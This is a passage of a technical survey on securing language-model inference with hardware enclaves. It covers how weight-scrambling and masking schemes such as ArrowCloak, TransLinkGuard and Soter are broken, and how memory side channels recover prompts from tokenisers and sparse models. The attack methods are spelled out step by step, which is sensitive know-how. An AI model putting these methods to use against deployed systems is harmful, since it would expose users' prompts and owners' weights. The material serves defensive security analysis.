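ArrowCloak could also use several secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with a task that has two possible answers, so a useless copy would agree with the original about half the time. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic the enclave does with the amount it would do if it performed all the protected multiplications itself.

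| Secret vectors | Agreement with the original | Enclave's share of the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

By the time the copy is useless, the enclave might as well do the multiplications and leave the GPU out.

### Which scrambling schemes could be secure?

A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined the schemes as a group. They showed that the weight scrambling in seven published designs, including ArrowCloak, Soter and TransLinkGuard, is a special case of one formula:

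(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

*S* changes a small number of individual weights. *L* is a low-rank mask, which adds combinations of a few secret vectors, as ArrowCloak does with *v*. *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Repeating or reordering these steps always gives the same formula, so designers cannot gain security by combining them differently.

Each step leaves most of the columns' directions intact. Scaling and shuffling never mix one column with another, *S* leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, and *L* affects only a few of the hundreds of directions in which a column can point. An attack called Collapse exploits all of these weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, against five published schemes and the general formula. The stolen copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% for a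 thief who had the unprotected weights and 62.5% for a black-box thief. The tests covered only the scrambling of the weights, so they do not show how well any additional protections in the complete systems would have worked.

Collapse also exploits schemes that change their secret numbers regularly. The changes are meant to stop an attacker from studying one version for long, but each one gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. Collapse compares at least four of these versions to separate the weights from the masks. Designers using these schemes may therefore be better off changing the numbers less often.

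Zhou and colleagues propose two further steps that mix columns with one another and rows with one another. Against this version, the copies averaged 62.2% accuracy, about the same as in a black-box attack, but results varied widely. With one of the smaller Qwen models, the copy reached 66.9% on a two-answer task where the black-box attack got 51.2%, so the exposed weights may still have helped. Zhou and colleagues also did not adapt Collapse to the new steps, and they explicitly do not claim general security for them.

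A prototype of the proposal took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-base, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. The GPU spent about 5 of those 903 milliseconds on arithmetic, and most of the rest went to moving data and making corrections in the enclave. A better implementation would presumably reduce this time, since the prototype ran Python in the enclave and sent data through network sockets.

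### Do Amulet and MirageNet avoid these weaknesses?

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scrambles matrices more thoroughly. It multiplies a matrix *X* by random matrices on both sides to get *PXQ*, so every number in the result depends on many numbers in the original. The earlier attacks look for individual columns that have kept their direction, and this mixing does not preserve those directions. Amulet therefore does not fit the formula that Collapse breaks.

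It is also fast for a design of this type. The enclave scrambles the whole model once and stores it in ordinary memory. For each request, the enclave masks the input, the GPU runs the entire network on the masked data, and the enclave unmasks the result. This takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference but is 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the enclave.

Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the scrambled model reveals nothing about the original weights. If the proof holds for the complete system, the criticism does not apply to Amulet. An independent check would be useful for two reasons. First, phone owners can choose their own inputs and observe every resulting masked value, over as many requests as they like, while the scrambled model stays the same. Second, ArrowCloak failed because of a pattern that was visible across the whole matrix but not in any single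 column, so a proof has to cover everything the attacker sees, taken together. Neither of the 2026 attack papers tested Amulet.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents ConvShatter, a method for protecting convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images and whose weights come in small blocks called kernels. ConvShatter subtracts a combination of random kernels from each real one, adds decoy kernels and shuffles the order. The enclave stores the combination and uses it to correct the GPU's results. On small image classifiers, ConvShatter ran at about 71% of the speed of the same system without scrambling, compared with 56% for an older scheme called GroupCover. The abstract also states that ConvShatter reduces overhead by 16%, but that number has a leftover note beside it to replace it with the real value.

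Stolen copies were on average 0.56 times as accurate as those from a black-box attack, compared with 1.14 for GroupCover and 1.95 for ShadowNet. A figure below 1 overstates the protection, because a thief can always ignore the scrambled weights and carry out the black-box attack instead. It means that the scrambled weights misled the attack that the researchers chose. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained copies from scrambled weights without unscrambling them first. Those copies averaged about 40% accuracy, well below the black-box result, although Collapse could recover nearly everything from the same weights.

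ConvShatter's structure gives further reason for doubt. The algorithm that Zheng and colleagues present subtracts the same combination of random kernels from every kernel in a layer, so the combination is a shared secret vector, much like ArrowCloak's *v*. Another version in the paper varies the combination from kernel to kernel but uses only a few random kernels, so the mask is low-rank. ConvShatter also shuffles the numbers within each kernel by input channel, so the 2026 attacks would need some adaptation. No one has shown that ConvShatter is broken, but it appears to share the weakness that broke ArrowCloak.

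### Why hiding data does not protect the answer

Nearly all of these designs assume that the host is honest but curious, so they can't detect a wrong result. In the ArrowCloak example, the GPU should return 103. If it returns 113, the enclave subtracts 57, divides by 2 and passes 28 to the next layer instead of 23. As with the masked risk score earlier, the host can cause this error without knowing the secret numbers.

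Some of the papers use "integrity" in a different sense. Zheng and colleagues use it to mean that the enclave recovers the same output as the original model when the GPU works correctly. YerbaBuena protects the integrity of the user's input on its way into the enclave, but it doesn't protect the computation of the middle layers, which run outside the enclave.

Wrong answers on a phone matter if malware controls the operating system, or if someone else relies on the answer, such as a bank whose app checks the customer's face. Otherwise they may be unimportant, since the phone's owner has little reason to deceive themselves.

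Some designs could add a check on the GPU's results. Multiplying an input by scrambled weights is still a matrix product, so the enclave could apply Freivalds' check to it, though it would have to prepare the check again whenever it changed the scrambling. SpliTEE would need a check that tolerates rounding errors, like VeriAttn's, and SpliTEE's noise makes those errors larger. Amulet would be the hardest to check, because its enclave has access only to the masked input and the final result, not the steps in between.

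The designs' secrecy guarantees also depend on an honest host. They do not cover a GPU that returns wrong results on purpose and observes how the enclave's next masked message changes.

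## What happens when the enclave reuses its precomputed random values?

Slalom's enclave uses each mask once, and preparing the correction for a mask takes a full matrix multiplication. Some systems avoid this work by storing a few random vectors with their corrections and mixing them in new proportions for every request. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut can defeat both confidentiality and integrity. Its examples are TransLinkGuard, which protects the weights of a language model on a customer's device, and Soter, whose enclave also checks whether the GPU computes correctly.

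### How TransLinkGuard uses masks

TransLinkGuard scrambles a model by shuffling the rows of its weight matrices. With the earlier weights *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the GPU would hold [[3, 4], [1, 2]]. The input (5, 6) would give (21, 32) instead of the correct (23, 34), but shuffling the input to (6, 5) gives the correct result. Only the enclave knows the order, so a copy of the scrambled model is useless without it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *TransLinkGuard* that guessing the order is hopeless, because a matrix with *d* rows has *d*! possible orders and *d* is 4,096 in one common model.

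In one linear layer of each block, the host sees the activation both before and after the enclave shuffles it, so it could compare the two and work out the order. The enclave therefore adds a random mask before it shuffles, and subtracts the mask's effect from the GPU's result. Slalom uses the same additive blinding to hide the user's input. Here it hides the order of the weights from a user who may already know the input.

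Li and colleagues specify a new mask every time and suggest that the model owner or the enclave compute its effect in advance. They report that the enclave does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic while it answers a request. That figure excludes the advance computation, which takes as much arithmetic as the masked layer itself.

### How Soter hides its tests

Soter's enclave sends the GPU a mix of real activations and test inputs whose correct results are already known. If the GPU returns a wrong result for a test, the enclave stops. A host that could recognise the tests would return correct results for them and tamper with the results for the real activations.

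*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) avoids a fixed list of tests because the host would soon notice the repeats. Computing the answers to new tests from scratch would take too long, since linear operations can be 30 times slower on the CPU. Instead, the enclave stores ten test inputs and their answers for each outsourced operation. For every request, it picks some of the ten inputs, multiplies each by a random number and adds the results to make a new test. Because the operation is linear, combining the stored answers in the same way gives the correct answer to that test. The checks took about 10% of the running time for an image classifier and a translation model.

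Shen and colleagues tested Soter by randomly altering the weights on the GPU 10,000 times. Soter detected every change, and it detected 99.9% of them within ten tests. But altered weights affect test inputs and real inputs alike, so the experiment did not cover a host that treats the two differently. To show that a host could not tell them apart, they compared the distances between test inputs with those between real inputs and found similar distributions. As the example below shows, test inputs can share a pattern that this comparison would not detect.

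TSQP, a 2025 system for compressed networks on customers' devices, uses the same hidden tests, according to Saini and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues used their Collapse attack to break a group of schemes that includes TSQP's weight scrambling.

### What fresh randomness costs

Saini and colleagues measured how much time the enclave saves by using mixtures of stored vectors instead of fresh masks. They ran TransLinkGuard's protocol for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with SGX and an A100 GPU.

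| | Fresh masks | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer (ten vectors) | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Enclave computing time per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Wait for the first token (128-token prompt) | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second with eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

Fresh masks are slow because the enclave has to multiply each one by a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix. With stored vectors, it only adds up ten vectors and, separately, their ten precomputed products with that matrix.

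Saini and colleagues conclude that such delays effectively push designers towards the shortcut. Their comparison overstates the trade-off, because their code ran on a single CPU thread and prepared the fresh masks only after the request arrived. Both Li and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh propose preparing the masks beforehand. At 70 milliseconds per layer and 32 layers, the enclave could prepare masks for about 1,600 tokens in an idle hour, and their effects would need roughly 0.8 gigabytes of ordinary storage. That would suit a device that answers a few questions a day.

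### Why mixing does not create new randomness

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers and the enclave has stored two random vectors, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). It multiplies them by fresh random numbers *a* and *b* and adds the results, so every mask has the form

(*a*, *b*, 2*a* + *b*).

Nobody can predict *a* or *b*, but the third number is always twice the first plus the second. These masks therefore all lie on one plane (a subspace), whereas truly random masks could be any point in three-dimensional space.

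A host that knows the plane can cancel the mask. It doubles the first number it receives, adds the second and subtracts the third. For any mask on this plane the result is zero, so whatever is left comes from the activation. If the activation is (5, 6, 4), the result is always 12:

| Mask | What the GPU receives | Twice the first, plus the second, minus the third |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 6, 4) | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 |
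| (10, 20, 40) | (15, 26, 44) | 30 + 26 − 44 = 12 |
| (7, 1, 15) | (12, 7, 19) | 24 + 7 − 19 = 12 |

A host that can observe the masks' effects on several messages can work out the plane the masks lie in without knowing the stored vectors, because any two masks that point in different directions determine that plane.

In this small example, the host learns only one fact about an activation of three numbers. A real system leaks far more because its activations have many more dimensions than there are stored vectors. In the LLaMA layer above, an activation has 14,336 numbers and the masks vary in only ten directions, so 14,326 independent combinations of those numbers are unaffected by the masks.

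The host can use the same pattern to identify Soter's tests. If the two stored vectors were test inputs, every new test would also have the form (*a*, *b*, 2*a* + *b*). The host could tell that (3, 4, 10) is probably a test and that (3, 4, 9) is certainly a real activation. With thousands of dimensions, a real activation would almost never lie in the tests' subspace by chance.

Ten stored vectors contain only enough randomness for ten masks. If the vectors are truly random, the first ten mixtures are almost certain to be as good as ten independent masks, but every later one is a combination of the earlier ones. In the experiments, the attack on TransLinkGuard always failed when the host had learned fewer than ten directions and always succeeded once it had learned all ten. The enclave could stay safe by replacing the stored vectors after every ten uses, but that would take ten matrix multiplications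 for every ten masks, the same work as making a fresh mask each time.

### What the attacks achieved

Without the masks, the host can see how TransLinkGuard's enclave shuffles the activations, and can use that order to unscramble the weights. Saini and colleagues measured how long this took for one layer of four models, with ten stored vectors:

| Model | Numbers in the masked activation | Minutes per layer |
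|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 |

At this rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the largest would take about nine days. These times are for a single CPU thread, and an attacker could divide the work among many threads.

The recovered 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave. Unlike the attacks that match scrambled weights to a public pretrained model, this attack recovers the weights exactly and works even on a model its owner trained from scratch.

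The result applies to TransLinkGuard only if a developer adds the shortcut. Li and colleagues describe single-use masks and do not mention mixing stored vectors. Saini and colleagues attacked what they call a "TLG-like" system, arguing that TransLinkGuard would need stored vectors to run a large model fast enough. Soter's published design does use stored vectors.

The host can attack Soter without sending any unusual requests. Real activations vary from one request to the next, but the tests always come from the same ten-dimensional subspace, so the host can identify that subspace by comparing traffic from many requests. It can then process the tests correctly and alter the rest. Soter's integrity depends on keeping the tests secret, so this leak defeats it.

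### What the attacks assume

Both attacks work even against a flawless enclave and need no side channel. The host controls everything outside the enclave and knows the model's architecture and the protocol, but not the secret numbers. The attack on TransLinkGuard also requires the host to choose the activations that the enclave masks, and the enclave to answer over 14,000 such requests per layer without rejecting any. An honest-but-curious host would not do this, but Soter was designed to withstand a host that tampers.

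Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on their own simulations of the two protocols and used real SGX hardware only to measure speed. Relying on simulation matters little for TransLinkGuard, where the attack follows from the algebra, but it matters more for Soter, where the simulation used random values from a normal distribution in place of a trained network's activations. Activations from a trained network have patterns, and if these recur from request to request, the host may find it harder to isolate the tests. Running the attack on Soter's published code would show how much harder it is.

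### Can the shortcut be repaired?

Saini and colleagues tried two simple changes. In one, which Soter already uses, the enclave mixed a random selection of the stored vectors instead of all of them. The host needed more observations but still succeeded every time, because these mixtures lie in the same subspace as mixtures of all the vectors.

The other change was to store more vectors. The attack still always succeeded, and its running time grew only in proportion to the number of vectors. Memory also limits this defence, since a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer of LLaMA-3 8B, even if it stores nothing else. Keeping the number secret would not help either, because the host can find it by counting the independent directions it observes until no new ones appear.

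Adding vectors did not remove the leak in ArrowCloak either. With 512 vectors, the attack by Liu and colleagues still returned 99.98% of the shuffled columns to their original positions.

An enclave could also watch for suspicious requests and delay or refuse them. Saini and colleagues did not test this defense. It might hinder the attack on TransLinkGuard, which depends on unusual activations, but not the one on Soter, which works with ordinary traffic.

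Saini and colleagues discuss one remedy in most detail, a trusted server that sends the enclave single-use masks with their effects already computed. This removes the flaw, but the device then depends on a network connection, which many developers wanted to avoid by running the model locally. It must also download a lot of data. For LLaMA-3 8B, the effects alone come to about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 500 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer. Saini and colleagues consider it an open problem to compute the effects of fresh masks quickly on the device itself.

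### The same pattern in a newer design

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the shortcut in Talaria, a system designed to hide prompts and answers from the cloud provider. A confidential virtual machine handles the user's text, and an ordinary GPU multiplies masked activations by the provider's weights. The virtual machine must not learn the weights, so it needs the GPU's help to compute the masks' effects. It sends the GPU a fixed set of vectors once, stores the resulting products, and mixes them with fresh secret numbers for every token.

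The masks are mixtures of fewer vectors than an activation has numbers, so they are confined to a subspace, although Huang and colleagues state that they cover the full space of possible values. The number of vectors is deliberately limited because the virtual machine could otherwise calculate the weights from the stored products. The host can identify this subspace from the vectors, which the GPU received during setup. One of the paper's security proofs also assumes that every number in a mask is independent of the others, which is not true of these mixtures.

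In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Talaria reduced existing attacks' token reconstruction rate from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. An attack that first cancelled the masks might recover much more, depending on the number of stored vectors. If there were almost as many vectors as the activation has dimensions, little would be exposed.

### Why Freivalds' check can reuse its secret

Slalom also reuses a secret vector, the *s* in Freivalds' check, but this does not create the same weakness. Soter has to send its tests to the GPU to compute the answers, so each test gives the host another sample from the same subspace. Slalom's *s* never leaves the enclave, so the host gets no such samples.

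Freivalds' check would also take less work in the enclave than mixing stored tests. For a layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one round takes 18,432 multiplications once the enclave has prepared *Ws*. Mixing ten stored tests and their answers takes 184,320, and the GPU then has to process the extra input. Freivalds' check also examines the real answer, whereas a correct test result is only indirect evidence that the GPU processed the real input correctly.

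Soter would need other changes to adopt Freivalds' check. The check requires the input and output of every linear layer, but Soter sometimes lets the GPU run several operations in a row before returning a result. The GPU would have to send more data back to the enclave, and the enclave would need either exact whole-number arithmetic or a tolerance for rounding errors.

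## What can the host learn by watching an enclave run?

The attacks on TransLinkGuard and Soter used numbers that the enclave sent to the GPU. A host can also learn secrets from an enclave that sends out only encrypted data, because the two share a processor and memory. Encryption hides what each memory location contains, but not which locations the enclave uses or when. If the choice of location depends on a secret, the host can infer the secret from the location.

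The host has two main ways to observe an enclave's memory use. It manages the machine's memory, so it can temporarily block a 4-kilobyte page. When the enclave next needs that page, the enclave stops and the host receives the page's address. The host then unblocks the page and lets the enclave continue. For finer detail, the host can time memory accesses. The host and the enclave share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the time an access takes depends on what is in it. Timing therefore shows whether the enclave recently used a particular 64-byte cache line. On Intel's TDX, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the host can learn whether the enclave has used a line of private memory by timing an attempt to read it, even though the attempt fails.

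Watching in this way changes no data, so the user still gets the correct output, and attestation and Freivalds' check still succeed. It harms only confidentiality, unless the leaked secret protects the outputs. Hornetz and colleagues also recovered the secret key from an older style of encryption code that uses lookup tables. An attacker with the key to an enclave's messages could alter them as well as read them.

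### Branches that depend on the input

Matrix products leak little through their memory accesses because they read every weight in the same order for every input. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) showed that other steps do leak. The function that sets negative numbers to zero is usually written as a conditional, so the program takes different paths, using different memory addresses, for negative and positive numbers. A host that sees which path the program took learns whether the number was negative.

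Grover and colleagues used this to attack two small image classifiers. The attacker poses as a customer, sends the enclave up to 10,000 images with known labels, and records which path the program takes for each number in the last such layer. It then trains a simple statistical model to predict the label from these records. When another customer sends an encrypted image, the attacker records the program's path again and applies the model. The attack guessed the label correctly for 97% of handwritten digits and 71% of small colour photographs, compared with 99% and 79% for the classifiers themselves, but it did not recover the images. These figures assume the worst case, in which the host can record every address.

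The conditional steps in common networks all follow a pattern that Grover and colleagues call "assign-or-nothing", in which the program either writes a value to a variable or does nothing. For example, some layers keep only the largest of several numbers, using the rule "if *x* < *y*, set *x* to *y*". The safe version works in four steps.

1. Copy *x* and *y* into registers, storage cells inside the processor that the host cannot observe.
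2. Compare them there.
3. Use a conditional move, an instruction that overwrites the first register with the second only if *x* < *y*.
4. Write the first register back to *x* in memory, even if its value has not changed.

The program now reads and writes the same addresses in both cases.

Privado, which Grover and colleagues built, makes this change automatically. It searches the source code of Torch, a neural network library, for conditions that depend on private data and replaces them with conditional moves. The search could miss some kinds of code, so the researchers also compared complete records of memory use for all their test images. After the change, each model's records were identical.

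Across 11 image classifiers, Privado was on average 17.18% slower than the same networks outside an enclave, ranging from 27% faster to 90% slower. Most of the delay came from paging in the larger networks, and hiding the access patterns added only about 1%. This is a good result for networks of this type. However, Privado does not address timing, and it treats the network's architecture as public. Slalom's enclave computes the same non-linear functions and would need a similar fix to hide its access patterns.

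### How a tokeniser reveals the prompt

Almost every step of a language model's tokeniser depends on the input. To process the word "BPE" with the space before it, the tokeniser described earlier looks up the space, "B", "P" and "E" one after another. Each has its own address in the vocabulary table, and these addresses stay the same until the server restarts. A host that knows which address belongs to which entry can therefore spell out the word. The tokeniser then looks up neighbouring pieces that it may join, and these lookups also reveal how it divides the word into tokens.

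Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on Intel TDX with a tool called TDXRay. They targeted llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. It stores its vocabulary in a hash table, which sorts entries into numbered buckets. To find a piece of text, the program calculates its bucket number and checks the entries in that bucket in order until one matches. "Hello", for instance, is the second entry in bucket 2,813, after "PAINT". The host sees the program visit two pages and stop. The last cache lines it used could belong to "Hello" or "fection", but only "Hello" shares a bucket with "PAINT", so the host can tell that the text was "Hello".

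The host must first find the table in the enclave's memory. It sends prompts that repeat one token, then doubles the repetitions and looks for pages whose use also doubles. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and located the 2,175 pages that hold the 128,256 vocabulary entries. The host can then observe any number of prompts until the program restarts. The host needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights.

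Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, observing each one only once. The tokeniser tries many combinations of letters, which leaves extra fragments in the raw record, so they used another language model to pick out the original question. They measured how similar the recovered text was to the original by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text.

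| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from a second test, which used 500 invented personal profiles. Tokenising a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the attack.

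The experiments used a single-core virtual machine that handled one prompt at a time and ran the whole model on the CPU. Moving the model to a GPU would not stop the attack, because the tokeniser would normally stay on the CPU. A busy server that tokenises several prompts at once would probably be harder to observe, but the experiments did not cover this.

Answers can leak in much the same way, because the software looks up each new token in a table to convert it into text. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used this step to reconstruct the outputs of models on ordinary laptops and desktops. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on a third table, which the model uses to replace each token number with a vector. Neither attack involves an enclave. Weiss and colleagues' attacker is an ordinary program on the same computer, and it has far less control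 over that computer than a hostile host has over an enclave's machine.

### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious memory, or oblivious RAM, hides which table entry a program looks up by making any two equally long sequences of lookups look alike to an observer. The simplest method is to read the whole table for every lookup, but that is slow for a table with over 100,000 entries. A common alternative stores the entries in a tree. Each lookup reads a path from the root to a leaf and then assigns the entry to a new random path, so looking up the same entry twice reads two unrelated paths.

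Hornetz and colleagues tried oblivious memory with Llama's vocabulary on a desktop processor. Looking up a token took 53 to 369 times as long as with an ordinary table. They still consider this acceptable for short prompts, because a lookup takes only microseconds, much less time than the model needs to compute its answer.

Lee and colleagues disagree. They built their own tuned version of the tree method into a complete tokeniser, which then ran 19.3 times slower. This figure is lower partly because it covers the whole tokeniser, including steps that oblivious memory does not affect. The wait for the first token was 3.1 times as long on average, and up to 5.1 times for one model. Running the tokeniser on the GPU, where the host cannot observe memory use, was 632 times slower, because GPUs are inefficient at work that consists of many small decisions.

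Lee and colleagues' own system, OTRO, uses an older form of oblivious memory. The enclave stores the table in a secret random order, along with dummy entries, and keeps recently used entries in a small private list called a stash. For each lookup, it reads through the whole stash, then fetches the entry from the shuffled table if it wasn't in the stash, or an unused dummy if it was. The host sees one fetch from a new, random-looking location every time.

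Without reshuffling, this method makes the tokeniser 3.6 times slower. But the enclave must reshuffle the table once it has used up the dummies, which raises the slowdown to 114 times. OTRO reshuffles in the background. A tokeniser never changes its tables, so the enclave can keep many copies in different random orders without synchronising them. When one copy is used up, the tokeniser switches to the next while other processor cores reshuffle the first. For Llama-3.1-8B, OTRO keeps 29 copies, each of which serves 16,000 lookups, enough for about 1,000 tokens.

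OTRO also divides long prompts into chunks. The GPU processes one chunk while the CPU tokenises the next, which hides most of the remaining delay. Lee and colleagues tested the system in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. With three of the four models, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as on an unprotected system for 2,000-word prompts, a total wait of about 260 milliseconds. For 100,000-word prompts, it arrived 2.4% to 4.1% sooner than on the unprotected system. This gain came from the overlap between CPU and GPU work, not from oblivious memory. The unprotected system tokenised the whole prompt before the GPU started, so a fair comparison would give it the same overlap.

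The fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts. It is small enough that the GPU processes text faster than the CPU can reshuffle its tables, so the method suits larger models better. The copies also use 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, depending on the model. The slower tree method is good enough for converting answers back into text. It adds less than 1% to the time per token because the model takes tens of milliseconds to produce each one.

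OTRO does not hide the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how much the host can learn from the length using a list of 20,000 real prompts, assuming that the host has the list and wants to identify the user's prompt. The table gives the host's remaining uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely prompts.

| What the host observes | Remaining uncertainty | Equivalent number of prompts |
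|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.29 bits | 20,000 |
| Length only | 5.54 bits | About 46 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 1.60 bits | About 3 |
| Length and rounded number of lookups | 5.53 bits | About 46 |

OTRO therefore adds up to 1,599 dummy lookups per prompt to round the number up. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length alone narrowed the list to the equivalent of about two prompts, since few long prompts are exactly the same length. A real host has no such list and would learn much less about the wording. To hide the length as well, the user's software could pad prompts to a few standard sizes.

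OTRO's guarantee covers only the table lookups. The tokeniser keeps the word it is working on in a small buffer, and its use of this buffer can reveal the word's length and number of tokens. The system also does not hide how long processing takes.

### Models that skip inactive weights

Privado's approach relies on matrix products that read all their weights every time. Some software for language models instead skips weights that would be multiplied by zero, which can make inference up to twice as fast. In parts of these models, most activations are zero for any given token, but which ones are zero depends on the token, so the weights the software reads also depend on the token.

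In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used this to recover prompts and answers from an Intel TDX virtual machine that ran PowerInfer, one such program, on the CPU. The weights for one activation take up 6 or 8 kilobytes, more than a page, so the host can block their pages and see whether the enclave tries to use them. The host finds the right pages while the model loads, because the enclave reads the model file from a disk that the host controls.

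Blocking every page would slow the model noticeably, so the attack monitors only the weights for up to 100 activations in the first layer. Each activation gives a yes-or-no signal. Fifteen signals have 32,768 possible combinations, just enough in theory to distinguish the 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabulary tested. In practice the attack needs more signals because some tokens produce the same pattern.

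To turn the patterns into text, the attacker uses its own copy of the model. At each position, the copy ranks all tokens by how likely they are to come next. The attacker tries them in that order and picks the first one that produces the observed pattern.

With 100 signals, the attack's reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU for all five models and five collections of text. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and a perfect match scores 1. The attack slowed the models by 3.7% to 7.2%. With fewer signals, some errors were plausible enough to mislead the attacker. One reconstruction with 40 signals changed the date "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001" and got everything else right.

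TDXRay's attacker must be able to send prompts to the enclave but does not need the model's weights, while SparSEEty's attacker sends no prompts but needs the weights of the underlying public model. Private fine-tuning gave little protection against SparSEEty. Even when the models had small private additions, four of the five attacks scored at least 0.98 with 200 signals, and the fifth reached 0.91 with 400.

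The simplest defence is to read all the weights every time and accept the lower speed. Running the whole model on a GPU would also stop this attack. Splitting the work between a CPU and a GPU is less reliable. Jo and colleagues tested a split in which the CPU handled only the half of the activations that are least often active. The attack still recovered the text perfectly for three models and scored 0.90 for a fourth. It failed almost completely for the fifth, OPT-6.7b, because that model's most revealing activations were in the half the host could no longer see.

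Other shortcuts may create similar leaks. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Another is speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker learned about prompts by observing which guesses were correct. Developers who add such a feature to a model in an enclave would have to check it for leaks, even if the rest of the software is safe.

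### Message length and timing

Chatbots usually send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but not the size or timing of each message, and longer tokens generally produce longer messages. The host can record both size and timing, as can anyone else able to observe the user's internet connection.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. Hornetz and colleagues cite similar research by Carlini and Nasr, who learned limited information, such as the topic, by measuring how long a model takes to respond. The topic reveals much less than the full prompt, but it may be enough to show that someone asked about a particular illness.

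An enclave does not prevent this leak, because the answer has to leave the enclave to reach the user. To counter it, the software inside could send messages of equal size at regular intervals, but this would use more bandwidth and delay answers.

### Inputs, weights and architecture

All the attacks so far in this section expose inputs or outputs. Weights are harder to steal by watching memory, because a program normally reads them in an order that does not depend on their values. They become vulnerable when the program treats some values differently. Jo and colleagues cite research by Hua and others on chips that skip zeros to save work. The resulting pattern revealed the ratio between a layer's weights and its biases, the constants it adds after multiplying. They also cite an attack by Spielman and others that recovered weights from an enclave by blocking pages and running the program one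 instruction at a time.

The architecture leaks more easily than the weights. The number and size of a network's layers determine how much memory it uses and for how long, and several cache attacks have exploited this. Hiding the architecture would require dummy work to disguise the memory use. Privado instead assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture. That is reasonable for models based on public ones, but it leaves a company's secret design unprotected.

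An attacker near the device can learn all three kinds of secret from its power use and electromagnetic signals. Alhalawani and colleagues list earlier attacks that recovered a network's architecture from a microcontroller and weights from a small Nvidia GPU. In their own experiment, they held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran a 1-billion-weight Llama model without an enclave. With 97.2% accuracy, they could tell which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. Normal conversation would be harder to decode, because they fixed the processor's speed and used a prompt that made the model say "hello" followed by the word.

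### What vendors count as in scope

Like AMD, Intel leaves it to software developers to prevent these leaks. In April 2026, Intel responded to TDXRay by calling the method "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware, and said that developers can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines for software inside the enclave. The researchers tested only Intel processors, and their tool relies on Intel-specific features, but other researchers have shown cache attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines.

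Intel tries to make some attacks harder with TDX, which limits the host's ability to run an enclave one instruction at a time and keeps the tables that control the enclave's memory out of the host's direct reach. But the host can still have Intel's trusted software block a memory page, because cloud providers need this function to move virtual machines between computers. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting customers switch the function off if they don't need it. They also propose changing how the cache handles private memory, which would require new processors.

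In the meantime, software inside the enclave could look for signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of blocked pages. This might work against TDXRay's setup phase, which made the model run about ten times slower. SparSEEty would be harder to detect because it was designed to cause few interruptions.

Developers can protect neural networks themselves because the vulnerable parts are small and, as Privado and OTRO show, can often be fixed with little overhead. But a user cannot see whether a service has fixed them. With attestation, a user could insist on a version with a protected tokeniser, if the service publishes its code or an auditor has examined it. Hornetz and colleagues reported their attack to Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025.

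## Does attestation prove that the right model produced the answer?

Attestation identifies the software in an enclave, but proving which model produced an answer also requires knowing which weights the software loaded, what it did after start-up, and whether the answer came from the machine that supplied the attestation report.

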